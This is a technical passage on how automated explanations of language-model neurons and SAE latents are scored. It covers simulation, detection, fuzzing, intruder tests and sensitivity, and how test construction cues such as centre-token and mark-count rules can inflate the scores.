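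GPT-4 both wrote and scored the explanations. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the explanations reached a score of 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Even the best scores overstated how accurate the explanations were. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 scored highest. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts about a concept and on no others. Precision was 0.64, so the neurons did not fire in about a third of the cases where the explanations predicted they would.

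The correlation also leaves open whether the scorer's errors make any difference to the subject model. Bills and colleagues had a second score for this, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how far the subject model's output moves:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(mean)

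D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original next-token predictions and the altered ones. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. D(mean) is the value of D when the neuron is set to its average activation on every token. The score is 1 if substituting the predicted activations leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it changes the output as much as substituting the average does. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

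Paulo and colleagues argued that the exact strength of an activation matters less for SAE latents. The latents are inactive on almost every token, so predicting whether a latent is active captures most of the variation. They therefore treated an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier and proposed two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing. The table gives their estimates of the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.

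| Test | What the scorer predicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation of every token | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | Whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens fit the explanation | $676 |

An explanation can score well in detection by describing the right kinds of text, because the scorer does not have to find the active token. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and has to reject those with the wrong tokens marked. An explanation can score well on this task by naming the right words, even if it omits the context in which they activate the latent.

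### Three explanations of one latent

In a simplified version of Gao and colleagues' example, a latent fires on "stop" only when it directly follows "don't". One explanation, "the word 'stop'", is too broad. A second, "'stop' after 'don't', in a request", is too narrow. A third, "'stop' after 'don't'", is correct. The table shows what a scorer would predict for ten invented passages if it followed each explanation exactly.

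| Passage | Latent fires? | Too broad | Too narrow | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop the car | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Don't stop reading this yet | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trains don't stop here anymore | yes | yes | no | yes |
| They don't stop for lunch | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The bus stop was empty | no | yes | no | no |
| She can't stop laughing today | no | yes | no | no |
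| We had to stop driving | no | yes | no | no |
| I don't know his name | no | no | no | no |
| The river froze in January | no | no | no | no |
| He painted the fence blue | no | no | no | no |

The broad explanation predicts seven firings, of which four happen. The narrow one predicts two, both of which happen, but misses the other two actual firings. The next table gives the detection results, followed by the correlations that simulation would produce if each word were one token and every firing had the same strength.

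| Measure | Too broad | Too narrow | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4/7 = 0.57 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, all ten passages | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, first four passages only | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Balanced accuracy is the same for the two faulty explanations, so precision and recall are needed to tell whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow. The choice of passages also matters. Simulation has often used only passages in which the latent fires, and the broad explanation looks perfect on these (last row) because every "stop" in them follows "don't".

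EleutherAI, the research organisation where Paulo works, described this bias in a 2024 blog post on an early version of the pipeline. Detection has the same bias when the non-firing passages are a random sample of ordinary text, since few of them will contain "stop". Fuzzing can have it too. In the early version, the wrongly marked passages were ones where the latent fired but random other tokens were marked. A scorer given the broad explanation would accept a marked "stop" and reject a marked "car", getting every item right. Given the narrow explanation, it would wrongly reject "stop" in the passages about trains and lunch.

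An explainer that sees only passages where the latent fires cannot learn that it ignores "bus stop". OpenAI reported that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its explanation and revised it after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, apply the same idea with an agent that repeatedly proposes several competing explanations and writes prompts designed to distinguish between them. They report better explanations than from a single attempt, both on Gemma 2 models and on neurons in specially trained sparse models.

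### What Paulo and colleagues found

Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents are easier to explain than neurons in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To make the neurons sparser, they counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token as active. The table shows the median share of correct predictions, where guessing gives about 0.5.

| Units explained | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
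| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the explanations of neurons were hardly better than guesses. The wider Gemma SAE scored slightly higher than the narrower one, but the difference was small compared with the variation among latents. In the wider SAE, the middle half of latents had fuzzing scores between 0.67 and 0.86.

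Paulo and colleagues then compared the scoring methods on 800 explanations. Fuzzing and simulation ranked them similarly, with a Spearman correlation (the correlation between two rankings) of 0.75. Detection had a correlation of 0.73 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with simulation. This fits the design of the tests, since fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right token and detection does not.

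Disagreements between scores can help diagnose a faulty explanation. One latent fired on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because", and the explainer described it as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer identified "is" when it was marked, but it also predicted that the latent would fire in many other sentences with linking verbs. As with the broad explanation of "stop", the explanation gave the right kind of word but left out the context. Another explanation, for a latent that fires on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could tell a marked web address from other marked text but could not predict which part of the address would activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than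 one score for this reason.

To test which score best matches human judgment, they asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts, on a four-point scale from "not related" to a description of the active tokens. Fuzzing had the highest correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. With only 81 explanations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.69 runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.79, so fuzzing may not be better than the other two. Two scores that need less compute did clearly worse. One uses a small model to measure how similar the explanation is to each text, and had a correlation of 0.32. The other measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the text, and had a correlation of 0.34.

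All of these scores are based on the assumption that the input determines what a latent means, but some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. For such latents they proposed intervention scoring. They increase the latent's activation while the subject model writes, and measure how much this raises the probability a scorer assigns to the explanation after reading the text. An intervention strong enough to force the same words every time would be trivial to describe, so they compare latents only using interventions that change the model's predictions by the same overall amount.

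Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some latents that look uninterpretable in the usual pipeline have effects that a language model can describe. Huang and colleagues had found the converse problem in neurons, where even GPT-4's most confident explanations of what activated a neuron had little or no value for predicting its causal effect.

### Does the latent fire on new examples of its concept?

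Explanation scores also reveal little about a latent that fires on only part of its concept. Suppose a latent fires on half of all passages that mention watermelon, and one passage in 10,000 mentions it. The explanation "watermelon" then has a true precision of 0.5, since half of the firings it predicts do not happen. But a random sample of 100 passages on which the latent is silent has only about a 0.5% chance of including one that mentions watermelon, so the test would almost certainly find no false predictions.

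In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. To estimate this, they collect 15 short excerpts on which the latent fires: the ten with the highest activations and five sampled from the rest, favoring stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten new texts with the same properties as these excerpts. The sensitivity score is the share of new texts on which the latent fires.

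They do not give the generator an explanation. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the explanations were often too general. Leaving it out also makes failures easier to interpret, since a bad explanation cannot be the cause.

The generator could still be at fault if its texts do not resemble the originals. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, they rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the real examples and only one "unrelated". They also rated 83% of the 24 real texts that did activate the latent "indistinguishable", though with so few real texts the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. They rated all 16 texts written for a different latent "unrelated" or "weakly related".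 The check covered only latents with high explanation scores, where low sensitivity would be most surprising.

Tian and colleagues first examined a Gemma Scope SAE with about 1 million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with an automatic explanation score. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but those 82 are only about 6% of the high-scoring latents, and the rest fired on more than half of the new texts.

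Width had a clearer effect. Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at a width of about 65,000 to 0.85–0.87 at about 1 million, so the share of new texts that a latent missed roughly doubled. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often the latents fired. They also found the decline with width in seven smaller families of SAEs on two subject models, including Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues designed to prevent problems that appear as SAEs grow. The ReLU SAEs tended to have low sensitivity, but the results were too noisy to rank the designs with confidence.

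These averages exclude any latent that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples, or that often stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened its examples to about 20 tokens. This removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million. If the excluded latents are less sensitive than the rest, which seems plausible for those that depend on a long context, the true decline with width is steeper than the published one.

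Absorption is probably one cause of the decline, since a wider SAE has a larger number of specialised latents that can fire in place of general ones. A general latent may be easy to describe from the texts on which it fires, even though it fails to fire on others that fit the description. This would also explain how the wider Gemma 2 9B SAE could have slightly better explanation scores in Paulo and colleagues' comparison while wider SAEs do worse on sensitivity.

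### Judging a latent without describing it

An explanation score depends on the explainer as well as the latent. If the score is low, the latent may be incoherent, or the explainer may have received unhelpful examples or poor instructions. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) object to combining the two in one score. They also question the assumption that a latent is interpretable only if a short phrase can express its meaning.

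One response is to write explanations in a structured language instead of free text, as Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) did in *Semantic Regexes*. Their descriptions were about as accurate as free-text ones, but shorter and more consistent. This reduces vagueness but still requires a description. Paulo and Belrose instead define a latent as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that do not, even if they cannot put the difference into words.

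Their main test is intruder detection. The evaluator sees five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, all at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The active tokens are marked in those four, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. The evaluator has to pick the intruder, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. If the marked tokens were "2000 kg", "10 tons", "60 mg", "40 min" and "dog", most people would choose "dog", even if they had not thought of the phrase "units of measurement".

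Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from four TopK SAEs, trained on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They averaged 64% accuracy overall and 78% on excerpts with the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. People without a background in interpretability might have done worse.

They then gave the same task to language models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator, the Spearman correlation between the human and model scores was 0.83. In a separate comparison of several scoring methods, the Pearson correlation between human and model intruder scores was 0.75. The two figures are hard to compare because they use different measures of correlation and may come from different evaluator models. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time and agreed much less with the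 human scores.

Agreement between people sets a rough limit on how closely a model could match their scores. On 40 latents that both human evaluators judged, their scores had a correlation of 0.87, while Claude's had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with the two people. These figures are imprecise because each latent had only three to five items. In the main experiment, the human score for a latent came from 10 to 20 items. With 15 items and a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so some of the disagreement between people and models must come from noise.

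A variant of the test checks whether a latent means the same thing at every activation strength. All five excerpts activate the latent, but one does so at a different strength from the rest. If the latent only marked a concept as present or absent, the odd one out could only be found by guessing. When four excerpts had the strongest activations and the fifth had the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the fifth 51% of the time. With one strong excerpt among weak ones, its accuracy was below the 20% expected from guessing. Strong activations probably share a clear theme that weak ones lack, so the odd one out is noticeable only when the other excerpts are strong.

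Paulo and Belrose's second method, example embedding, is cheaper because it does not need a large language model. A small embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, so that similar texts have similar vectors. For a new excerpt q that activates the latent, the method computes

Δ = (average similarity of q to other activating excerpts) − (average similarity of q to non-activating excerpts)

It does the same for a non-activating excerpt, with the two groups swapped. If the latent responds to one kind of text, both differences should be large. The score summarises how well the differences separate the two groups, and a score of 0.5 is chance level.

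With an ordinary embedding model, example embedding scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with human intruder scores. The correlation rose to 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose further trained the embedding model on about 300 latents from a different subject model. They had chosen latents that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so the training may have made example embedding scores more like the scores from those two tests. Example embedding's correlation with fuzzing was 0.87, the highest between any two methods.

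The same comparison gives some evidence about the original objection. Fuzzing depends on a written explanation, yet its correlation with human intruder scores was 0.77, about as high as for intruder detection by a language model. The correlation for detection was only 0.48. If a large share of latents were clear to people but impossible to describe briefly, fuzzing should have correlated noticeably less well than intruder detection. Such latents may still exist, but they were probably a minority in these SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose do not give any examples.

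Intruder detection can also fail to distinguish a narrow latent from a broader one, and explanations can help with this. In the "don't stop" example, an evaluator might see four passages with "stop" marked and one about a frozen river. The word "stop" would be enough to identify the intruder, whether the latent fired only after "don't" or on every "stop". Both latents are interpretable by Paulo and Belrose's definition, and both would get a perfect score. An evaluator would need to test the latent on "bus stop" to tell which of the two it was.

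## How test construction changes explanation scores

The score for the same latent and explanation can change depending on where evaluators cut the test passages, which tokens they mark and which texts they sample. In one 2026 study, a rule that ignored the explanation scored higher than language models that had read it. In another, two random samples of text gave almost entirely different lists of the ten best-explained latents.

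### A rule that ignores the explanation

Neuronpedia is a public website that catalogues SAE latents with their explanations. It also stores the results of fuzzing tests, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit an explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 of these tests. They cover 500 randomly chosen latents from an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and the scorer was nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

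Each test has 20 passages that activate the latent and five that do not. To make an activating passage, the software cuts out a 17-token window around the token with the strongest activation, which normally puts that token ninth, at the centre. Chen found it there in 91.3% of activating passages. The software then marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's maximum activation, so the centre token is almost always marked. Non-activating passages have no activations to guide the marks, so the software picks positions at random. But it uses the same random seed each time, so the marks fall on the same few positions in every non-activating passage, and these almost never include the centre.

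A scorer could therefore do well without the explanation by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. This rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations averaged 0.838 (0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama). Chen calls such a rule explanation-free because it uses only how the passage was put together.

The number of marks also reveals which passages are activating. Activating passages have 1.9 marks on average and non-activating ones have 3.6, because the software uses different rules to decide how many tokens to mark in each. All the non-activating passages in a test have the same number of marks. Answering "no" for passages with exactly that number and "yes" for the rest gives a balanced accuracy of 0.969.

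Neuronpedia stored the passages, activations and verdicts, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. A wrong inference would affect the positions of the marks in non-activating passages. If those positions were spread evenly instead, the centre rule's accuracy would drop to 0.880 and the rule would beat the stored scorer in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance. The counting rule does not depend on the positions, so its result is more secure.

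### How much the marks can give away

Chen gives an upper limit for the balanced accuracy (BA) of any rule that looks at only one property of a passage, such as its number of marks:

BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the property is distributed in activating and non-activating passages. For any set of values, such as "one or two marks", the share of passages with a value in that set may differ between the two groups. TV is the largest such difference over all possible sets. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

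Suppose the passages in an invented test have the following numbers of marks.

| Marks | Activating passages | Non-activating passages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | +40 points |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | −40 points |

The largest gap is 40 points, so TV is 0.4 and no rule that only counts marks can exceed a balanced accuracy of ½ × 1.4 = 0.70. Answering "yes" to passages with one mark reaches this limit because it accepts 50% of the activating passages and rejects 90% of the others.

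A rule that uses only the number of marks accepts some numbers and rejects the rest. Its balanced accuracy is ½ (1 + a − b), where a is the share of activating passages it accepts and b is the share of non-activating passages it accepts. By definition, a − b cannot exceed TV, so the rule's balanced accuracy cannot exceed ½ (1 + TV).

The limit is close to 1 for delphi, the scoring software that EleutherAI maintains. By default, delphi no longer centres its passages on the strongest activation, but it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating passage, and only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. This gap alone gives a TV of at least 0.957, so a rule based on that one token can reach about 0.98. Chen measured 0.978 on passages built with delphi's code. He also found that the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for each latent. These findings concern the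 current code, and Paulo and colleagues may have used different passages for their published scores.

A test designer could fix this by giving each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating one. The marks would then have the same distribution in both groups, so by the formula, TV would be 0 and every rule that uses only the marks would score exactly 0.5. Chen derived this method but did not build a test with it.

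Removing the position cue leaves the counting cue in place. Newer Neuronpedia tests of latents from Gemma 2 2B use passages of 127 tokens, with the strongest activation anywhere in the passage. On these tests, the centre rule falls to 0.552, close to guessing, but the counting rule reaches 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers. These scores come from only 27 tests of 12 latents. SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, avoids both cues by showing its passages without marks. Its passages are also centred on the strongest activation, but a scorer judging the whole passage cannot use this.

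### Passage order in OpenAI's neuron data

Simulation, in which the scorer predicts an activation for every token, has a different weakness. OpenAI's published files for GPT-2 XL neurons list the five passages with the strongest activations before the randomly chosen ones. For 400 of these neurons, Chen used only the order of the passages, predicting an activation of 1 for every token in the first five and 0 for every other token. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

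GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this rule, and Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data. The result still shows that a simulator can do fairly well without knowing which tokens activate a neuron. For example, a neuron might fire on one token in the first of two four-token passages and on none in the second. Predicting the same activation for every token in the first passage and zero for the second gives a correlation of 0.38.

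Chen separates the two kinds of success with an identity:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r is the usual simulation score, and r_w is the correlation between predicted and real activations after subtracting their respective passage averages. r_w measures whether the simulator finds the right tokens within a passage. The correlation between the predicted and real passage averages is r_b. The share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages is η², and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

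A predictor given only each passage's true average would score exactly η. For the 400 neurons, η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score. Chen ran the same test with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev's average score was 0.197, which is 0.037 higher than GPT-4's. Under the identity, about 0.027 of this lead came from telling passages apart and only 0.010 from finding the right tokens within them.

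### A repaired test

Cropping also affects simulation scores. On Neuronpedia's 17-token passages, predicting activation only at the centre token gives an average correlation of 0.73 for the 500 random latents. On a smaller set of about 50 latents, this fixed guess scored 0.72, while Jev scored 0.48 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.39, even though both models were given the explanations.

Chen first tried joining four cropped passages into one longer text. This only moved the cue, because the strongest activations then fell at the centre of each passage. Predicting activation at those four points scored 0.496, slightly higher than Jev's 0.476.

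The fix that worked was to use fresh web text. For 49 latents, Chen cut 64-token windows in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and added an equal number of random windows. Chen then had to recompute the activations. GPT-2 treats the first token of any input unusually, so the SAE was trained with a marker at the start of each text. Without that marker, the first real word received most of the SAE's total activation, and the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's values, compared with 0.98 when the marker was included.

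| Prediction on the new windows | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Centre token only | 0.003 |
| Best single position for all latents | 0.015 |
| Jev, shuffled explanations | 0.013 |
| Jev, real explanations | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanations | 0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real explanations | 0.194 |

A shuffled explanation belongs to a different latent, so the gap between the real and shuffled scores comes from the content of the explanation. For Jev, 0.285 of the 0.331 gap came from finding the right tokens within a window. Jev's developer has not disclosed its architecture or training data, and two open models of the same type could not do the task at all on OpenAI's neurons. Llama's result is therefore important because it shows that an ordinary open-weight model can also pass the repaired test. Llama's lead is less secure, though, because a rule that used the true activations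 to choose the best position separately for each latent did about as well.

### Did the cues change any conclusions?

A cue that raises every score by the same amount would not change the ranking of latents. Chen tested whether the cropping had distorted the ranking, and decided in advance that the sign of distortion would be Jev's scores on the cropped passages correlating more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the new windows. The rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre rule and 0.73 with the new windows, so the test did not show that the cue reorders latents.

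This is weak reassurance because the test used only one scorer and 49 latents, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.52 to 0.06. When Chen tried the decision rule on invented scores that mixed the two influences, it detected a problem only once the cropping had a weight of about 0.6, so the test could have missed a moderate distortion. Jev's average also fell from 0.48 on the cropped passages to 0.33 on the new windows, but the new windows were longer and included more random text, so the cue may not explain the whole drop.

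It is also unclear whether the stored scorers used the cues. For each of three scorers, Chen found only 16 passages on which the centre rule gave the wrong answer. The scorers got most of these right, which suggests they used the explanation. However, they did somewhat better on latents where the counting rule did well (rank correlation of about 0.3). They may have used the number of marks, or the scorers and the rule may both do better on latents that fire sharply.

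The risk is greater for a scorer trained on such data. Chen trained a small network on explanations and cropped passages for 360 latents to predict which tokens each latent fires on. It scored 0.526 on 100 other latents, while the same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the new windows, the version with explanations fell to 0.193. A small scorer trained on stored passages could easily learn mostly where the software crops them.

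Fuzzing scores may still be useful. Paulo and colleagues found that they agreed fairly well with human ratings, which would be surprising if scorers ignored the explanations. But the level of a score means little by itself. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because counting marks can achieve 0.97.

### Changing one choice at a time

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied a different problem. They repeated the whole scoring process while changing one choice at a time, to see how much each choice affected the score. Their subject models were Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They aimed for about 250 active latents in each experiment and varied five things:

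- the corpus, with general text from the Pile and C4, Wikipedia articles, and code from GitHub
- the draw of examples, with five random samples of ten passages from the 100 that activated the latent most
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording of the explanation, with three paraphrases of each original
- the architecture of the SAE: BatchTopK, Matryoshka or ReLU

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. The scoring methods were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is high if the passages that express the concept are also the ones with the strongest activations. The table shows the percentage of variance in scores attributed to each choice.

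| Subject model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
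| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

van der Ben and colleagues conclude that a difference between two papers' scores may reflect their procedures and not their SAEs. The exact percentages are less certain than the table suggests. The main text of the paper gives some different values, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on simulation with Pythia. Each row also adds up to about 100% without any share for differences between latents, although the statistical model includes such a term. The figures therefore seem to divide up only the variation due to these five choices.

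Average scores differed between architectures, even though architecture accounted for only small shares of the variance. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.60 for the Matryoshka SAE, 0.68 for BatchTopK and 0.76 for ReLU. That range of 0.16 is slightly larger than the difference between the Pile and GitHub code. Researchers usually compare SAEs by averages over hundreds of latents, which cancel out much of the noise in individual scores. The variance shares may therefore make such comparisons look worse than they are.

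The averages do not show which architecture is better either, because the SAEs also differed in L0, the average number of active latents per token. On Apertus, Matryoshka had the highest average simulation score (0.68) and BatchTopK the lowest (0.51). The published sparsity figures imply an L0 of about 4,100 for the Apertus ReLU SAE, compared with about 160 for the other two.

### Why the draws differed so much

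The averages for the five draws contain a puzzle. These are the average simulation scores.

| Subject model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

If the software had sampled passages independently for each latent, chance differences would mostly average out. With 239 latents for Pythia, chance should move the average by only about 0.02. Instead it moved by more than 0.6, and in almost the same pattern for two unrelated models. Purity shows a similar pattern. Something must have made certain draws harder for most latents at once. The software may have used the same random seed for every latent, so that a given draw always took the same places in the list of the 100 strongest passages. Van der Ben and colleagues do not explain the pattern. If a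 shared seed caused it, part of the variance they attribute to random sampling is an effect of how they built the test.

Individual scores were also unstable. For one Pythia latent, the explainer described algebraic equations and variable assignments in all five draws. Three of the printed explanations are identical, but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the explanations were the same, the difference in simulation scores must come from the test passages or the scorer's predictions.

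Some of this instability may be specific to their version of simulation. They describe it as predicting a value for each token, but their published prompt calls for one number per text. If they computed the correlation over about 20 texts, the number they used for detection, the standard error would be about 0.17 for a latent with a true correlation of 0.5. Correlations over thousands of tokens would normally be more stable.

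Their claim that fuzzing is unreliable under every condition calls for similar caution. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. If almost every latent scores close to chance, there are few real differences to measure, and the ranking will be mostly noise. Paulo and colleagues obtained much higher fuzzing scores, so the problem may lie in this implementation.

### The effect on the top-ranked latents

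Researchers often use scores to pick a few latents for closer study, and then the ranking matters more than the average score. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring latents before and after each change. They report the overlap as a multiple of what chance would produce. The table converts their results for Pythia into the approximate number of latents the two top-ten lists shared. By chance, the lists would share about 0.4 latents.

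| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Explainer | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Wording of the explanation | 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

A shared random seed would not by itself explain the first row, because a shift that affects all latents equally cannot change their order. Someone who selected ten latents by simulation score, then repeated the process with new examples, would probably get ten different latents. Rewording the explanation changed the rankings much less, except for fuzzing. The figures for the explainer come from a single pair of models and are very uncertain. For simulation, the 95% interval runs from about chance level to six shared latents.

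Changing the corpus also changed the rankings. This is not always a fault, since a latent for programming syntax should be easier to explain from code than from an encyclopedia. But van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores differed even between the Pile and C4, which both contain general text.

### What to publish with a score

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers report the corpus and its size, the explainer and its version, the number of activating examples and how they were selected, and the number of independent draws. They also want at least one measure of stability, and suggest repeating the evaluation with several draws because this is the easiest factor to vary. One stability measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. They treat a value below 0.5 as poor. The other is the overlap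 between top-ranked lists, which should be at least twice the chance level. In their own data, simulation had an intraclass correlation of about 0 across draws and 0.86 across paraphrases on Pythia, so a paper should state which factor it varied.

A stable score can still be misleading, since a cue present in every run produces the same inflated result each time. Chen therefore recommends publishing the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, measured on the same passages. The score counts as evidence about the explanation only if it is higher than this baseline and falls to the baseline or below when the explanations are shuffled. For simulation, he also recommends reporting how much of the score comes from finding the right tokens within passages.

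These lists could also include each SAE's L0 and width, and the scorer and its prompt, which van der Ben and colleagues held fixed and left off their checklist. Researchers should also publish the test passages with their marks. Neuronpedia's stored tests lacked only the marks, and their absence is the main source of doubt about the centre rule.

Using several models does not replace these checks. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement among several explainers and scores as a sign of reliability. Checking for agreement can help locate a bad explanation, but scorers that see the same badly constructed passages can all make the same error.

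## What the explaining model and the explained model know

A well-built test can show that an explanation is poor, but not why. The explainer may not have learned the concept that the latent represents, or the subject model may not have learned the distinction that the explanation describes. Published comparisons show gains from stronger explainers and from better evidence about each latent. The evidence that a language model has special insight into its own latents is weaker than it first appears.

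### One low score, three possible causes

*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) applied SAEs to medical search. The SAEs decompose the output of text embedders, which turn a whole query or passage into a single vector, so a latent fires on a passage rather than a token. One latent, labelled "kidney stones", was active on a passage that calls the condition "urolithiasis". A scorer unfamiliar with this word would have had only a mention of "stone episodes" as evidence, and could easily have marked a correct explanation as wrong.

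Suppose we test a similar latent on 20 passages: five about kidney stones, five about gallstones, five about other medical subjects and five about everyday life. Two of the kidney stone passages mention surgery. The table shows three ways the explanation could get a low score.

| What went wrong | Latent fires on | Explanation | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explainer does not know the terms | Kidney stones | "medical terms" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
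| The subject model does not distinguish the two kinds of stone | Kidney stones and gallstones | "kidney stones" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The explainer's examples all mention surgery | Kidney stones | "surgery for kidney stones" | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

An evaluator can't identify the cause from the scores because they are too similar, but can find it by changing one thing at a time. If the explainer lacks the vocabulary, a more knowledgeable one should do better with the same examples. If the examples are unrepresentative, the same explainer should do better with more varied ones.

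A latent that fires on both kidney stones and gallstones will never match the explanation "kidney stones", whoever writes it, but it would perfectly match "stones in the kidney or gallbladder". Explanation scoring uses the latent's firing as the ground truth, so a gap in the subject model's knowledge lowers the score only if the explanation draws a finer distinction than the model does. When the ground truth is a human concept, as with labelled texts or an ontology, rewording the explanation cannot make up for the gap.

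The SAE could also have missed a distinction that the subject model makes. To check, an evaluator can train a classifier on the full activation vectors to separate the two groups of passages. If the classifier can separate them but no single latent can, the activations contained the information and the SAE did not isolate it. The passages should not contain the words "kidney" and "gallbladder", because the classifier may detect only those words.

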